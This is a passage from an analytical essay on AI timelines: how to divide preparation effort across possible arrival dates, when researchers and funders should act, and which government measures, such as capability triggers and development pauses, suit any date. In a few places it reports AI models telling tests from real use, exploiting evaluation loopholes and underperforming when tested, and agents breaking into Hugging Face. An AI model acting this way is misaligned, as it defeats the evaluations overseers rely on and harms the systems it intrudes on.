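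She argued in 2025 that the sceptics' dates had moved to roughly where the alarmists' dates used to be. As Forethought restates it, many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ege Erdil has moved his median date for the automation of remote work from about 2063 to 2045. Marcus ridicules predictions that AI will match people within two or three years, but he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". If preparations take 15 years, people who hold these views should want to start now, for the same reason the alarmists gave a decade ago.

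A reader who replied to Toner on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that timelines had become short only among people she knew in technology circles. Two months earlier, when someone asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed, and one answered, "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI systems, but thought people in technology might equally underestimate how hard physics is.

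Toner's description doesn't fit everybody. The expert panel's overall median is still about 30 years away, outside the 10 to 20 years that she and Ord attribute to the sceptics. But the argument for starting early requires only a moderate chance that AI arrives in the years when a delay would leave people unprepared, even if most people don't expect it within 20 years. We can't tell from the physicists' laughter how small they think that chance is. Even on the 2023 survey's forecast for the automation of every occupation, preparations that began in 2026 and took 15 years would have more than a 10% chance of finishing too late.

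## How to divide effort when the date is unknown

People who start preparing now still have to choose what to prepare for. Testing the safety of today's language models could be very useful if human-level AI arrives in 2029, and nearly useless if it arrives in 2050 with a different design. Training a generation of officials could help a lot by 2050 but would probably come too late for 2029. Planning for the median year is a tempting shortcut.

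### Planning for a median

By transformative AI, Toby Ord means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away, or from about 2029 to the 2120s. A plan made for 2038 would suit only one part of that range.

Narrower forecasts have the same problem. In his Forethought essay, Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On this forecast, a planner who assumed the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. That planner would have nothing ready if AI came earlier, and would have skipped the slow projects that could have helped if it came later.

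Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a broad probability distribution for the date. Well-informed people disagree widely about it, and anyone who names a narrow range has to assume that the others see things less clearly, which is true only about half the time. One reader of Ord's essay on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that he should have narrowed his uncertainty at least as far as Eli Lifland has. But Lifland's range is also broad, with 43 years between the 10% and 90% points of his August forecast for the Automated Coder.

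### Probability times leverage

Suppose a single planner has to divide all the work of preparing for AI among several possible arrival periods. The planner needs to estimate each period's probability and its leverage, which is how much a given amount of effort would change the outcome if AI arrived then.

The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of effort. If the problem might take ten researchers or ten thousand, each doubling of effort is about equally likely to be the one that solves it, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

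Write p for the probability of a period, k for its leverage and x for its share of the effort. The planner wants to make this sum as large as possible:

p₁k₁ ln(x₁) + p₂k₂ ln(x₂) + p₃k₃ ln(x₃) + …

A little more effort on period 1 adds p₁k₁/x₁ per unit. If the same effort would add less in period 2, the planner should move effort from period 2 to period 1 until the two amounts are equal. Each period's share of effort is then proportional to its probability times its leverage.

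Here is the rule applied to one invented set of probabilities and two invented sets of leverage:

| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Share of effort | Milder leverage | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 3 | 41% | 1.5 | 31% |
| Middle | 35% | 2 | 38% | 1.25 | 36% |
| Late | 40% | 1 | 22% | 1 | 33% |

With the stronger leverage, early arrival gets the most effort even though it is the least likely. With the milder leverage, the effort is split almost equally.

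Which set of leverage figures is right matters surprisingly little. A planner who uses the stronger figures when the milder ones are true gets the same result as dividing 96% of the effort perfectly, so the mistake wastes about 4%. Extreme bets waste far more. A planner who puts 90% on early arrival and 5% on each of the others wastes about half the effort, even if the stronger figures are true.

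The rule also narrows the practical gap between people with very different forecasts. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI in each of four periods: before 2039, 2039 to 2050, 2050 to 2065, and the rest of the century. The remaining 20% is for later or never, when work done today would probably make little difference. With leverage of 3, 2, 1 and 1, arrival before 2039 gets 43% of the effort. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, with equal leverage for every period, 37% of the effort goes to arrival after January 2033. The two medians are 27 years apart, but neither forecast supports putting nearly all the effort into one period.

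Hardly anyone is in this planner's position. A foundation that supplies 2% of the money should look at what everyone else is funding and give to whatever the field as a whole underfunds. Suppose the field already spends 60% of its effort on early arrival, 30% on middle and 10% on late. An extra dollar would then do about three times as much good on late arrival as on early, even with the stronger leverage.

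Ord suspects that the AI safety community may be in something like this position. He strongly recommends that governments and academics do more to hedge against early arrival, but he thinks the people already working on the problem hedge heavily and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full account of who is working on what.

The example also shows how neglect can be counted twice. People often give early arrival high leverage, such as a k of 3, because few others are preparing for it. But the rule already allows for neglect, since extra effort gains more where x is small.

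### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, noted that his estimated arrival dates were getting earlier and asked whether he should favour plans for early arrival by more than its probability warranted. He gave their neglect as the reason to do so, but was very unsure how the considerations balanced.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for early arrival in a reply to the Forethought essay. He gives about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He agrees that people should take the whole range seriously, but thinks most of them should still work on early arrival, for these reasons:

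- Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then.
- Less will have changed, so it is easier to aim the work at the right companies and techniques.
- Early arrival is more dangerous, and he thinks most work achieves more where the danger is greater.
- People may think more clearly about something close and concrete.

He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if human-level AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if it comes early. A method for detecting deception in current models might be adapted for later ones, while a plan for the AI industry of 2045 would probably not help in 2028.

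Ord agrees with part of this. He thinks AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing a project too late. His main reply is that the effects of slow work can grow. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he reckons it has had thousands of times the effect he would have had by giving alone. The effects of founding a research field or training students can grow in a similar way. But Ord chose this example in hindsight, knowing it had succeeded, and most new organisations never get near 10,000 members.

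Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, adds a consideration that both sides had mostly left out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people reflect and bargain well.

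Taylor's result was 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and MacAskill's was 54% higher. By these estimates, lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if the date is 2035 does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if the date is 2027. Both rated 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more control over AI by then.

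They concluded from this that leverage depends on who is acting. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start at once, and may well reduce the risk more if human-level AI arrives early, by enough to make up the difference. Funders can't easily spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they should give more weight to dates near 2035. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively plan for 2045, because the world is more likely to have avoided a takeover if human-level AI arrives then.

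These numbers are very rough. MacAskill's estimate of how good the future would be is about a quarter of Taylor's, and they admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. But they have good reason to doubt that everyone has more leverage if AI arrives early. Greenblatt's reasons are strongest for people who can do useful technical work this year, and are much less useful for deciding where a student or a large foundation should put its effort.

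Another reader of Ord's essay pointed out a danger in acting as if AI is about to arrive. The reader wrote that companies such as Anthropic reason that powerful AI may come soon, so they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then they push the forefront forward. If that is right, some work justified by early dates makes those dates more likely.

### Which kind of work to do first

When people do the work matters as well as how much they do. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, Ord gave what he called nearsightedness as the reason for leaving work until later. A person who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safe may find that developers have dropped that kind, that someone else would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. He thought specific research done in 2014 might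 easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done near the time it was needed.

Other kinds of work lose value if people put them off. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, its members should find out early. Skills and political influence are worth more to someone who has longer to use them. Recruits bring in further recruits, so an hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord was less sure about a final reason to start early, which is that some research has to be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper.

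The expert surveys of the time gave median dates of 2040 or 2050, so Ord thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on growth, training and choosing a direction, and leaving most of the specific research for later. That decade is over, and his own median date is now only 12 years away. By his reasoning, much of the effort should have moved to that research by now.

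Movement-building also has less time to compound. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If an hour of movement-building grows at those rates, it becomes two to eight hours by 2035. Reaching a hundred hours would take about 21 years at the higher rate and 48 at the lower one.

A reader of the 2014 essay asked whether 25 years was really such a long time. If AI could arrive in 10 years or 50, and most safety research would happen after the first 20, then a researcher who started at once would supply a much larger part of the work in the early case. Cotton-Barratt turned this idea into a calculation in 2015. He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"), and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for rough estimates. These were the medians:

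- "Soon" was 0.22 times as likely as "later".
- They could aim work at "soon" 1.5 times as well, because they could see what would be needed.
- The "later" problem would receive 10 times as much work in total before anyone needed a solution.

With logarithmic returns, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work done, so work on "soon" was worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3 times as much as work on "later". Although "soon" was less likely, work on it was worth more because so few people would have had time to do it.

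That calculation assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite assumption, that a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more at every later date. The result then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on the total it will eventually receive. His colleagues thought the "later" problem had received three times as much as the "soon" problem, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on "later" was worth about one and a half times as much as work on "soon".

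He thought the truth lay between the two, and concluded that neither kind of work was hugely better than the other. The inputs don't support a stronger conclusion. Estimates of how much more work the "later" problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Taking the lowest answer to every question makes work on "soon" worth about an eighth as much as work on "later", and taking the highest makes it worth about 150 times as much.

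Cotton-Barratt's "soon" means AI arriving by 2035, which looks much more likely now than it did to his colleagues. If AI is as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years, and nothing else changes, his formulas give 15 and 3, which both favour "soon". But many more people now work on AI safety, which lowers the first figure. The second still favours "soon" as long as AI is at least a third as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years.

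### A researcher choosing a project

Suppose a researcher can do a useful project in a few months or a better one in five years. The quick project helps whenever AI arrives, but the slow one is worthless if AI arrives before it is finished. On Ord's forecast, the slow project keeps 80% of its value, so the researcher should choose it if it would be at least 1.25 times as good as the quick one if finished in time.

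That figure assumes equal leverage. If work does three times as much good when AI arrives within five years, the quick project gains from that and the slow one doesn't. This is how much better the slow project has to be on three forecasts:

| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives within five years | Equal leverage | Triple leverage for early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 8% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
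| Ord | 20% | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| Kokotajlo, as quoted by Ord | about 50% | 2 times | 4 times |

Some projects could meet these demands, even in the bottom row. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI comes first. The table shows why Greenblatt and Ord can give different advice without either making a mistake. A project that is twice as good as the quick alternative passes easily on Ord's forecast but fails on Kokotajlo's if early work has triple leverage.

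Levin (2026) considers a similar choice in *Timelines to what?*, written for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Someone can take a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that will make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If we use a median date for transformative AI of the end of 2033, the two options tie, because the job gives seven years of work and the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven.

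Levin then replaces the median with a distribution, and the degree narrowly wins. He also argues that the arrival of a certain kind of AI is the wrong thing to put dates on. What matters to this person is when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and some of those will come after the technology does. He borrows rough figures from Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. If the person's effect in each period is proportional to its importance, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20, or 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45, or 63. (After 2036 the two are equal.)

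Accounting for leverage reverses the result. Levin counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work between 2029 and 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as effective. The weights for the four periods become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and the job now wins by 87 to 61. He concludes that it's better to start immediately, even with less ability to help.

But there is very little evidence for the multiplier of three. Levin adapted it from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and he says it may well be totally wrong. On the simple scoring above, the job beats the degree if work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as work in the following years. So someone who finds Greenblatt's reasons even mildly convincing should take the job, unless they think Ord's reasons cancel them out, in which case the degree is better.

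Levin notes that a degree is also a fairly safe slow project, because its holder can use it whatever form AI takes. Researchers studying how to govern the AI of the 2040s, by contrast, have to guess what that AI will be. Ord made this point about nearsightedness in 2014, and it suggests that people preparing for late arrival should mostly acquire things they can redirect, such as skills, money and trusted institutions.

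### A funder choosing a portfolio

A funder can hedge in a way that a single researcher can't, by backing several kinds of project at once. MacAskill and Taylor give examples for each part of such a portfolio. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Outreach to students and support for politicians now in junior offices take longer to produce results. Building up AI safety research in China also takes a long time, and it matters more if AI arrives late, because China is then more likely to be in the lead.

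Ord describes how different 2035 might be. China may have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may demand laws that no legislature would consider today. A funder preparing for that world should be willing to support some ideas that have no chance now. It should also be less willing to give up its principles to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or the government.

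Funders also have to decide how fast to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) modelled a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and invests whatever it doesn't spend. The main finding was that the funder should spend 5% to 35% of its capital a year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. For a hard safety problem, the best rate over the rest of the decade was about 35% with a median date of 2030, but only about 5% with a median of 2050, because the funder then did better by letting its money grow first.

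These results are for a funder in 2022, when 2030 was eight years away. A funder in late 2026 whose median forecast was around 2034 would be in a roughly similar position. The model also handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters more the later AI arrives.

Cook and Corlouer's funder faces an S-shaped curve instead of the logarithmic one. The first money achieves little, then returns rise steeply, then they level off. Dividing effort in proportion can go wrong here because it may leave every period with too little to reach the steep stretch. In the model, saving everything for the chance that AI comes late is only occasionally the best choice for a funder who thinks it will probably come too soon to do anything about. This happens when success needs a lot of preparation, the funder discounts the future very little, and influence over AI developers either stays cheap or doesn't matter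 much.

Keeping some money back also lets a funder respond to a warning that AGI is coming. In one version of the model, the funder gets six months' warning and can spend a tenth of its money in that time. This raised the discounted chance of success by 36% compared with no warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, the increase was 56%. However, somebody has to recognise the warning, and the funder needs to know beforehand what to spend the money on.

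### What to tell officials and the public

Ord fears that officials who hear that the date is very uncertain tend to make one of two mistakes. One is to treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date is most convenient. A minister who doesn't want to deal with AI can note that some experts expect it after 2050 and plan for that. On the expert panel's figures, this ignores a 40% chance that AI will arrive by then, and under the allocation rule it amounts to giving the early periods no effort.

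The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord says a minister who waits is in effect choosing the bluntest and least effective responses, because only those will still be quick enough by then.

The way forecasters talk can make both mistakes more likely. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo summed up his forecast as "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five". Kokotajlo actually gave a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. People also feel entitled to complain if a named year arrives and nothing has happened. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because the media reported the AI 2027 scenario as a sharp prediction.

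Ord prefers the summary that an intelligent policymaker might reach after discussing the forecast: the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, it could be next year or six presidential terms from now, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord admits that this understates how much information the forecast contains. A government deciding between a two-year project and a ten-year one needs to know more than "no idea".

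A few probabilities can convey most of a forecast. The expert panel's, for example, could be summarized as a 1 in 5 chance of AGI before 2039, a 3 in 5 chance by 2065, and a 1 in 5 chance that it comes after 2100 or never. This summary gives no single year that could be mistaken for a prediction. Ord believes both that AI could transform the world within a few years, as people who worry about it often say, and that it will more likely take 10 to 20, as more cautious people often say. He thinks arguments between these two groups account for much of the apparent disagreement, and stating the probabilities prevents such arguments.

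The forecaster also has to define the event being forecast. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can plan for it from below, but once inside they can't say exactly when they entered. He suggests three possible signs of transformative AI: it has the power to take over the world, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the rate of technological progress. A reader replied that these might happen years apart and would need separate forecasts.

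Another reader pointed out that historians have the same difficulty dating the end of the Middle Ages, which they mark with events ranging from the fall of Constantinople in 1453 to Luther's theses in 1517. That 64-year spread does little harm in a history book, but in a plan for AI, even a five-year gap between two definitions could determine whether a project finishes in time.

### How much better forecasts would be worth

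Some people who have worked on these forecasts think the field should do less forecasting. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Brundage (2022), a policy researcher at OpenAI who had published forecasts himself, thought the early surveys and models had served their main purpose, which was to show that AGI this century was reasonable to discuss. He also thought a few more surveys would not persuade the people who still doubted this.

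He also doubted that more accurate forecasts would change what anyone should do. In 2020 he and his colleagues were confident that AI would become much better at producing text and images within two years. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare much. They still had to examine each system once it existed and coordinate with other organisations as they went along. Most of what he wanted done, such as better risk assessment, serious regulation and basic safety research, seemed worth doing as fast as possible under any reasonable forecast.

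Brundage conceded that the right actions would be different if AGI were one year away instead of a hundred. That is a large exception, because Ord's 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. Evidence that ruled out half of that range would be very valuable to anyone choosing between a quick project and a slow one. Brundage's argument is better understood as doubt that more research can produce such evidence, and the history of the surveys partly supports him.

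Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the funder model to estimate how much a funder gains from a more accurate forecast. He compared forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder that switches from being nearly certain of the later forecast to being nearly certain of the earlier one, and changes its spending to match, raises its discounted chance of success by about 40%. The opposite switch raises it by about 20%. But an undecided funder gains very little from a small shift, such as from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier forecast.

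Research on when human-level AI will arrive is most useful to people who are very confident about the date, if it can show them that they are wrong. It is less useful to people who already take a wide range of dates seriously, because a plan spread over several periods changes only slightly when the probabilities change.

Research time may now be better spent estimating leverage, or how much more useful early work would be, than forecasting when AI will arrive. Forecasters have worked on timing for years through surveys, models and tournaments, while the leverage figures come from five colleagues' guesses in 2015, an adapted staff survey and two people's rough calculation. In Levin's example, raising the leverage figure from 1 to 1.5 is enough to change a person's career. Cotton-Barratt said in 2015 that such estimates had received little attention, and that people might improve them considerably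 just by comparing their reasons.

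## What governments have done and which measures suit any date

The US government took a position on when human-level AI would arrive, and what officials should do about it, several months before Grace's team published its first survey. Governments have since become much more active on AI, but they have said much less about when it might reach human level.

### The American report of 2016

The 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Science and Technology Council, defines general AI as a future system at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer called machines with broad human-level intelligence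 "very unlikely" within 20 years.

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". One of its reasons, which didn't depend on the date, was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems AI was already causing, funding research on more advanced systems, and watching developments around the world for early warning of anything that might require a change of policy.

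The date was the weaker of the two reasons. A footnote in the report says expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 was then 14 years off. Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority in 2016 because he gave transformative AI a 10% chance within 20 years. One could fairly call 10% "very unlikely", so he and the officials may have had much the same forecast and drawn different conclusions from it.

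The other reason was sound for most of what a government could do in 2016, when nobody had a powerful general-purpose system to restrict. It doesn't settle the most contested decisions of 2026, whether to hold back a particular model or slow down the whole field, because those depend a great deal on whether the fears are justified.

### The evidence dilemma

Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, advised on the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

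This dilemma would exist whatever the date of human-level AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss how capabilities might develop up to 2030 and consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible. They make no policy recommendations.

Waiting may not bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A minister who delays a decision until the tests improve might find in two years that they are less informative than they are now.

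The dilemma is also much more serious for some measures than for others. Requiring companies to report serious accidents produces evidence, whereas a treaty halting the training of large models would prevent people from gathering some of the evidence that could show whether the treaty was necessary.

### What governments said and did in 2025 and 2026

The British and Indian ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 safety report based their case on present AI and mentioned no date for human-level AI. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, wrote that the pace of progress required an up-to-date, shared understanding of what AI can do. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, praised tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific actions if a model reaches a threshold. He also tied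 safety to fair access to data and computing power.

Most of the dates China's government has set are targets for adopting AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. On the risks, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed systems to monitor AI, give early warning of its dangers and respond to emergencies. That September, Chinese officials revised a safety framework and added preventing loss of control to its principles. These safety measures would make sense whether human-level AI was five or fifty years away.

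Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for evaluating the most advanced models and giving early access to them. In June, his government also used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both measures applied to particular systems that existed or would soon exist. But Trump opposed slowing AI development in general because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

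His reason doesn't depend on a forecast date either, though it is stronger if powerful AI is near. Losing a year to a rival could matter enormously in 2028 but very little if human-level AI is thirty years away. Voters may not share his priorities. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 80% of adults in an October poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

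Incidents seem to have moved the debate more than forecasts did. In September 2026, Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers had brought the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public discussion. He also thought that competition between the companies could make a slowdown unlikely. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who had come to believe they couldn't safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everybody.

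The expert panel that gives even odds of AGI by the late 2050s expects governments to act long before then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. (The June export controls didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.) Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model, and to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected one later thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not its release.

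So these experts think governments will respond to a dangerous ability in a particular system about 25 years before the panel's median date for AGI. That date is nearly irrelevant to an official deciding whether to restrict such a system.

### How much each measure depends on the date

Other decisions depend on the date, some heavily. A government may find that AI comes later or is safer than it expected, or that it comes sooner or is more dangerous. These are the main drawbacks of each kind of measure in both cases.

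| Measure | If AI comes late or the risk is low | If AI comes early or the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and technical staff | Salaries and test budgets, partly repaid by work on existing AI | Officials may see the danger but lack the power or time to respond |
| Incident reporting | Paperwork for companies | The first serious report may come after the harm |
| Safety research | Some methods go out of date before anyone needs them | Results may come too late |
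| Safeguards that a test result triggers | Regular testing, and some false alarms | The test may miss the ability, or the response may be too slow |
| Broad limits on development | Years of lost benefits and intrusive enforcement | The same costs, plus a false sense of security if the limits fail |

The measures in the first three rows are useful at almost any date because they also help with AI that already exists. An official who understands language models can investigate fraud or cyberattacks in 2027 and advise on human-level AI in 2045. The measures would be less useful if AI companies automate most of their research in 2027, because a government that starts recruiting specialists now would have only a few of them in place by then.

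Preparations of this kind can also pay off in ways nobody planned. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for encryption that would withstand quantum computers, although nobody knew when a quantum computer would be able to break existing encryption. It published the first finished standards in 2024. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 the White House's cyber office and two security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and the government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to the new encryption. The officials were reacting to recent events, but they had something to recommend only because others had started work years earlier, without a reliable date for the threat.

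Each of these measures could do some harm. Some safety research makes AI more useful and so may speed up its development. For example, the training method that taught chatbots to follow instructions came partly from safety researchers. Monitoring can also become an excuse for delay, since an early warning is of little use to a government that hasn't decided how it would respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor would base policy mostly on measures like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask governments to respond faster to new evidence and to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology recommends early-warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and for researchers who probe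 AI systems. It also encourages those who defend against attacks, such as software developers, to use AI. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2029 would welcome nearly all of these measures but would want more.

### How a trigger works

A trigger lets a government or company prepare a burdensome measure now without imposing it yet. It consists of a test, a threshold and a response that takes effect when a system crosses the threshold. In a simple example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the developer then has additional duties. Computation is easy to count but a poor measure of danger, because as algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model below the threshold.

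AI companies have tied other safeguards to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a much lower threshold for acting than proof of danger. If the safeguards were unnecessary, some biologists got unhelpful answers to legitimate questions, but by waiting for proof the companies might have helped somebody make a weapon.

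A trigger has to go off early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose a government decides that AI agents become dangerous when their 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year. The response is strict security and outside supervision at every company with such a system, which takes 12 months to put in place. Testers check the best models every three months, so a model could be above the threshold for almost three months before anyone notices. The trigger therefore has to come 15 months before the danger:

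threshold = 2,000 / 2^(15 / doubling time in months)

The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and at that rate the threshold should be about 110 hours. Public models had reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, so they would pass the threshold in the summer of 2027 and become dangerous in autumn 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it used to, a threshold of about 450 hours would be low enough, and models would pass it in early 2029.

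Suppose the government expects the slower rate and sets the threshold at 450 hours, but progress continues at the faster one. Models would then go from 450 hours to 2,000 in less than eight months. Since the next test could be up to three months away, officials could have under five months to finish a response that takes twelve. If they instead set the threshold at 110 hours and progress slows to the old rate, the response will be ready more than a year before anyone needs it. Either mistake would put the timing off by months, while a government that planned around a single arrival date could easily be wrong by decades.

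The government still has to forecast how fast AI will improve, but only over the next year or two, and forecasters have a fairly good record over such periods. The 2,000-hour figure is the weaker part of the example, because nobody knows how long a time horizon would be dangerous. If the true figure is 200 hours, models will reach it about three months after passing the 110-hour threshold, and the response will again be too late.

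Models that behave differently when tested could also score below a threshold they should have crossed. Testers can reduce this risk by lowering the threshold or by treating an inconclusive result as positive, though both cause more false alarms. Testers also need access to the models that companies use internally, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated at the time. A threshold has no effect if a government abandons it under commercial pressure once a valuable product crosses it.

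### Broad limits on development

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive before 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The value of such a delay depends heavily on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If companies would have built it in 2029, the world gains eleven years to prepare. If they wouldn't have built it until 2055, the policy would not delay it but would still slow progress in medicine and everything else that AI research could have improved.

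The expert panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI before 2039, and presumably less for superintelligence, so on that forecast the proposed delay would probably be unnecessary. Kokotajlo gave expert-level AI a 76% chance of arriving before 2037, so on his forecast the delay would probably be needed.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in a scenario where AI is about to take over the writing of software and fast development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A one-year pause with more safety research would lower that chance by 60 percentage points if everything researchers learn still applies to later systems, and by about 44 if only half of it does. In one version, where half the knowledge carries over but improvements in AI make safety research three times as productive, it is best to wait nine months before pausing, though the wait improves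 the result by only about three points. The pause would also delay every later improvement for customers by a year.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares racing, a pause that both sides observe, and a pause by the leader alone. With its baseline settings, racing leads to a global catastrophe 80% of the time. A two-year joint pause lowers this to 6.7%. If only the leader pauses, the chance is 29% at best, and the rival overtakes after 12 months. The advantage of a joint pause also shrinks over time, as the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years of full compliance. An agreement that both sides have good reason to keep in its first year may therefore be much harder to sustain in its third year.

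The models' catastrophe figures are mostly assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% even if progress is rapid. If the true risk without a pause is 1%, no pause can lower it by more than one percentage point, but customers still wait the full year. The models are more useful for comparing a pause by one side with a joint pause. A pause by one side does much less good in them, which gives some support to Trump's worry about China. But the results also suggest that a joint pause would be worth far more than winning the race if the danger is even roughly as large as the models assume.

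A broad limit also needs a way to end. A fixed end date, such as 2040, relies on a forecast of how long safety research will take. Negotiators could instead agree on what researchers would have to show before development resumed. Without an agreed condition, one country may think the research is finished while the other thinks it has barely begun. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and which methods would address them. According to the paper, their answers are likely to be contradictory at first, with some unexpected agreement.

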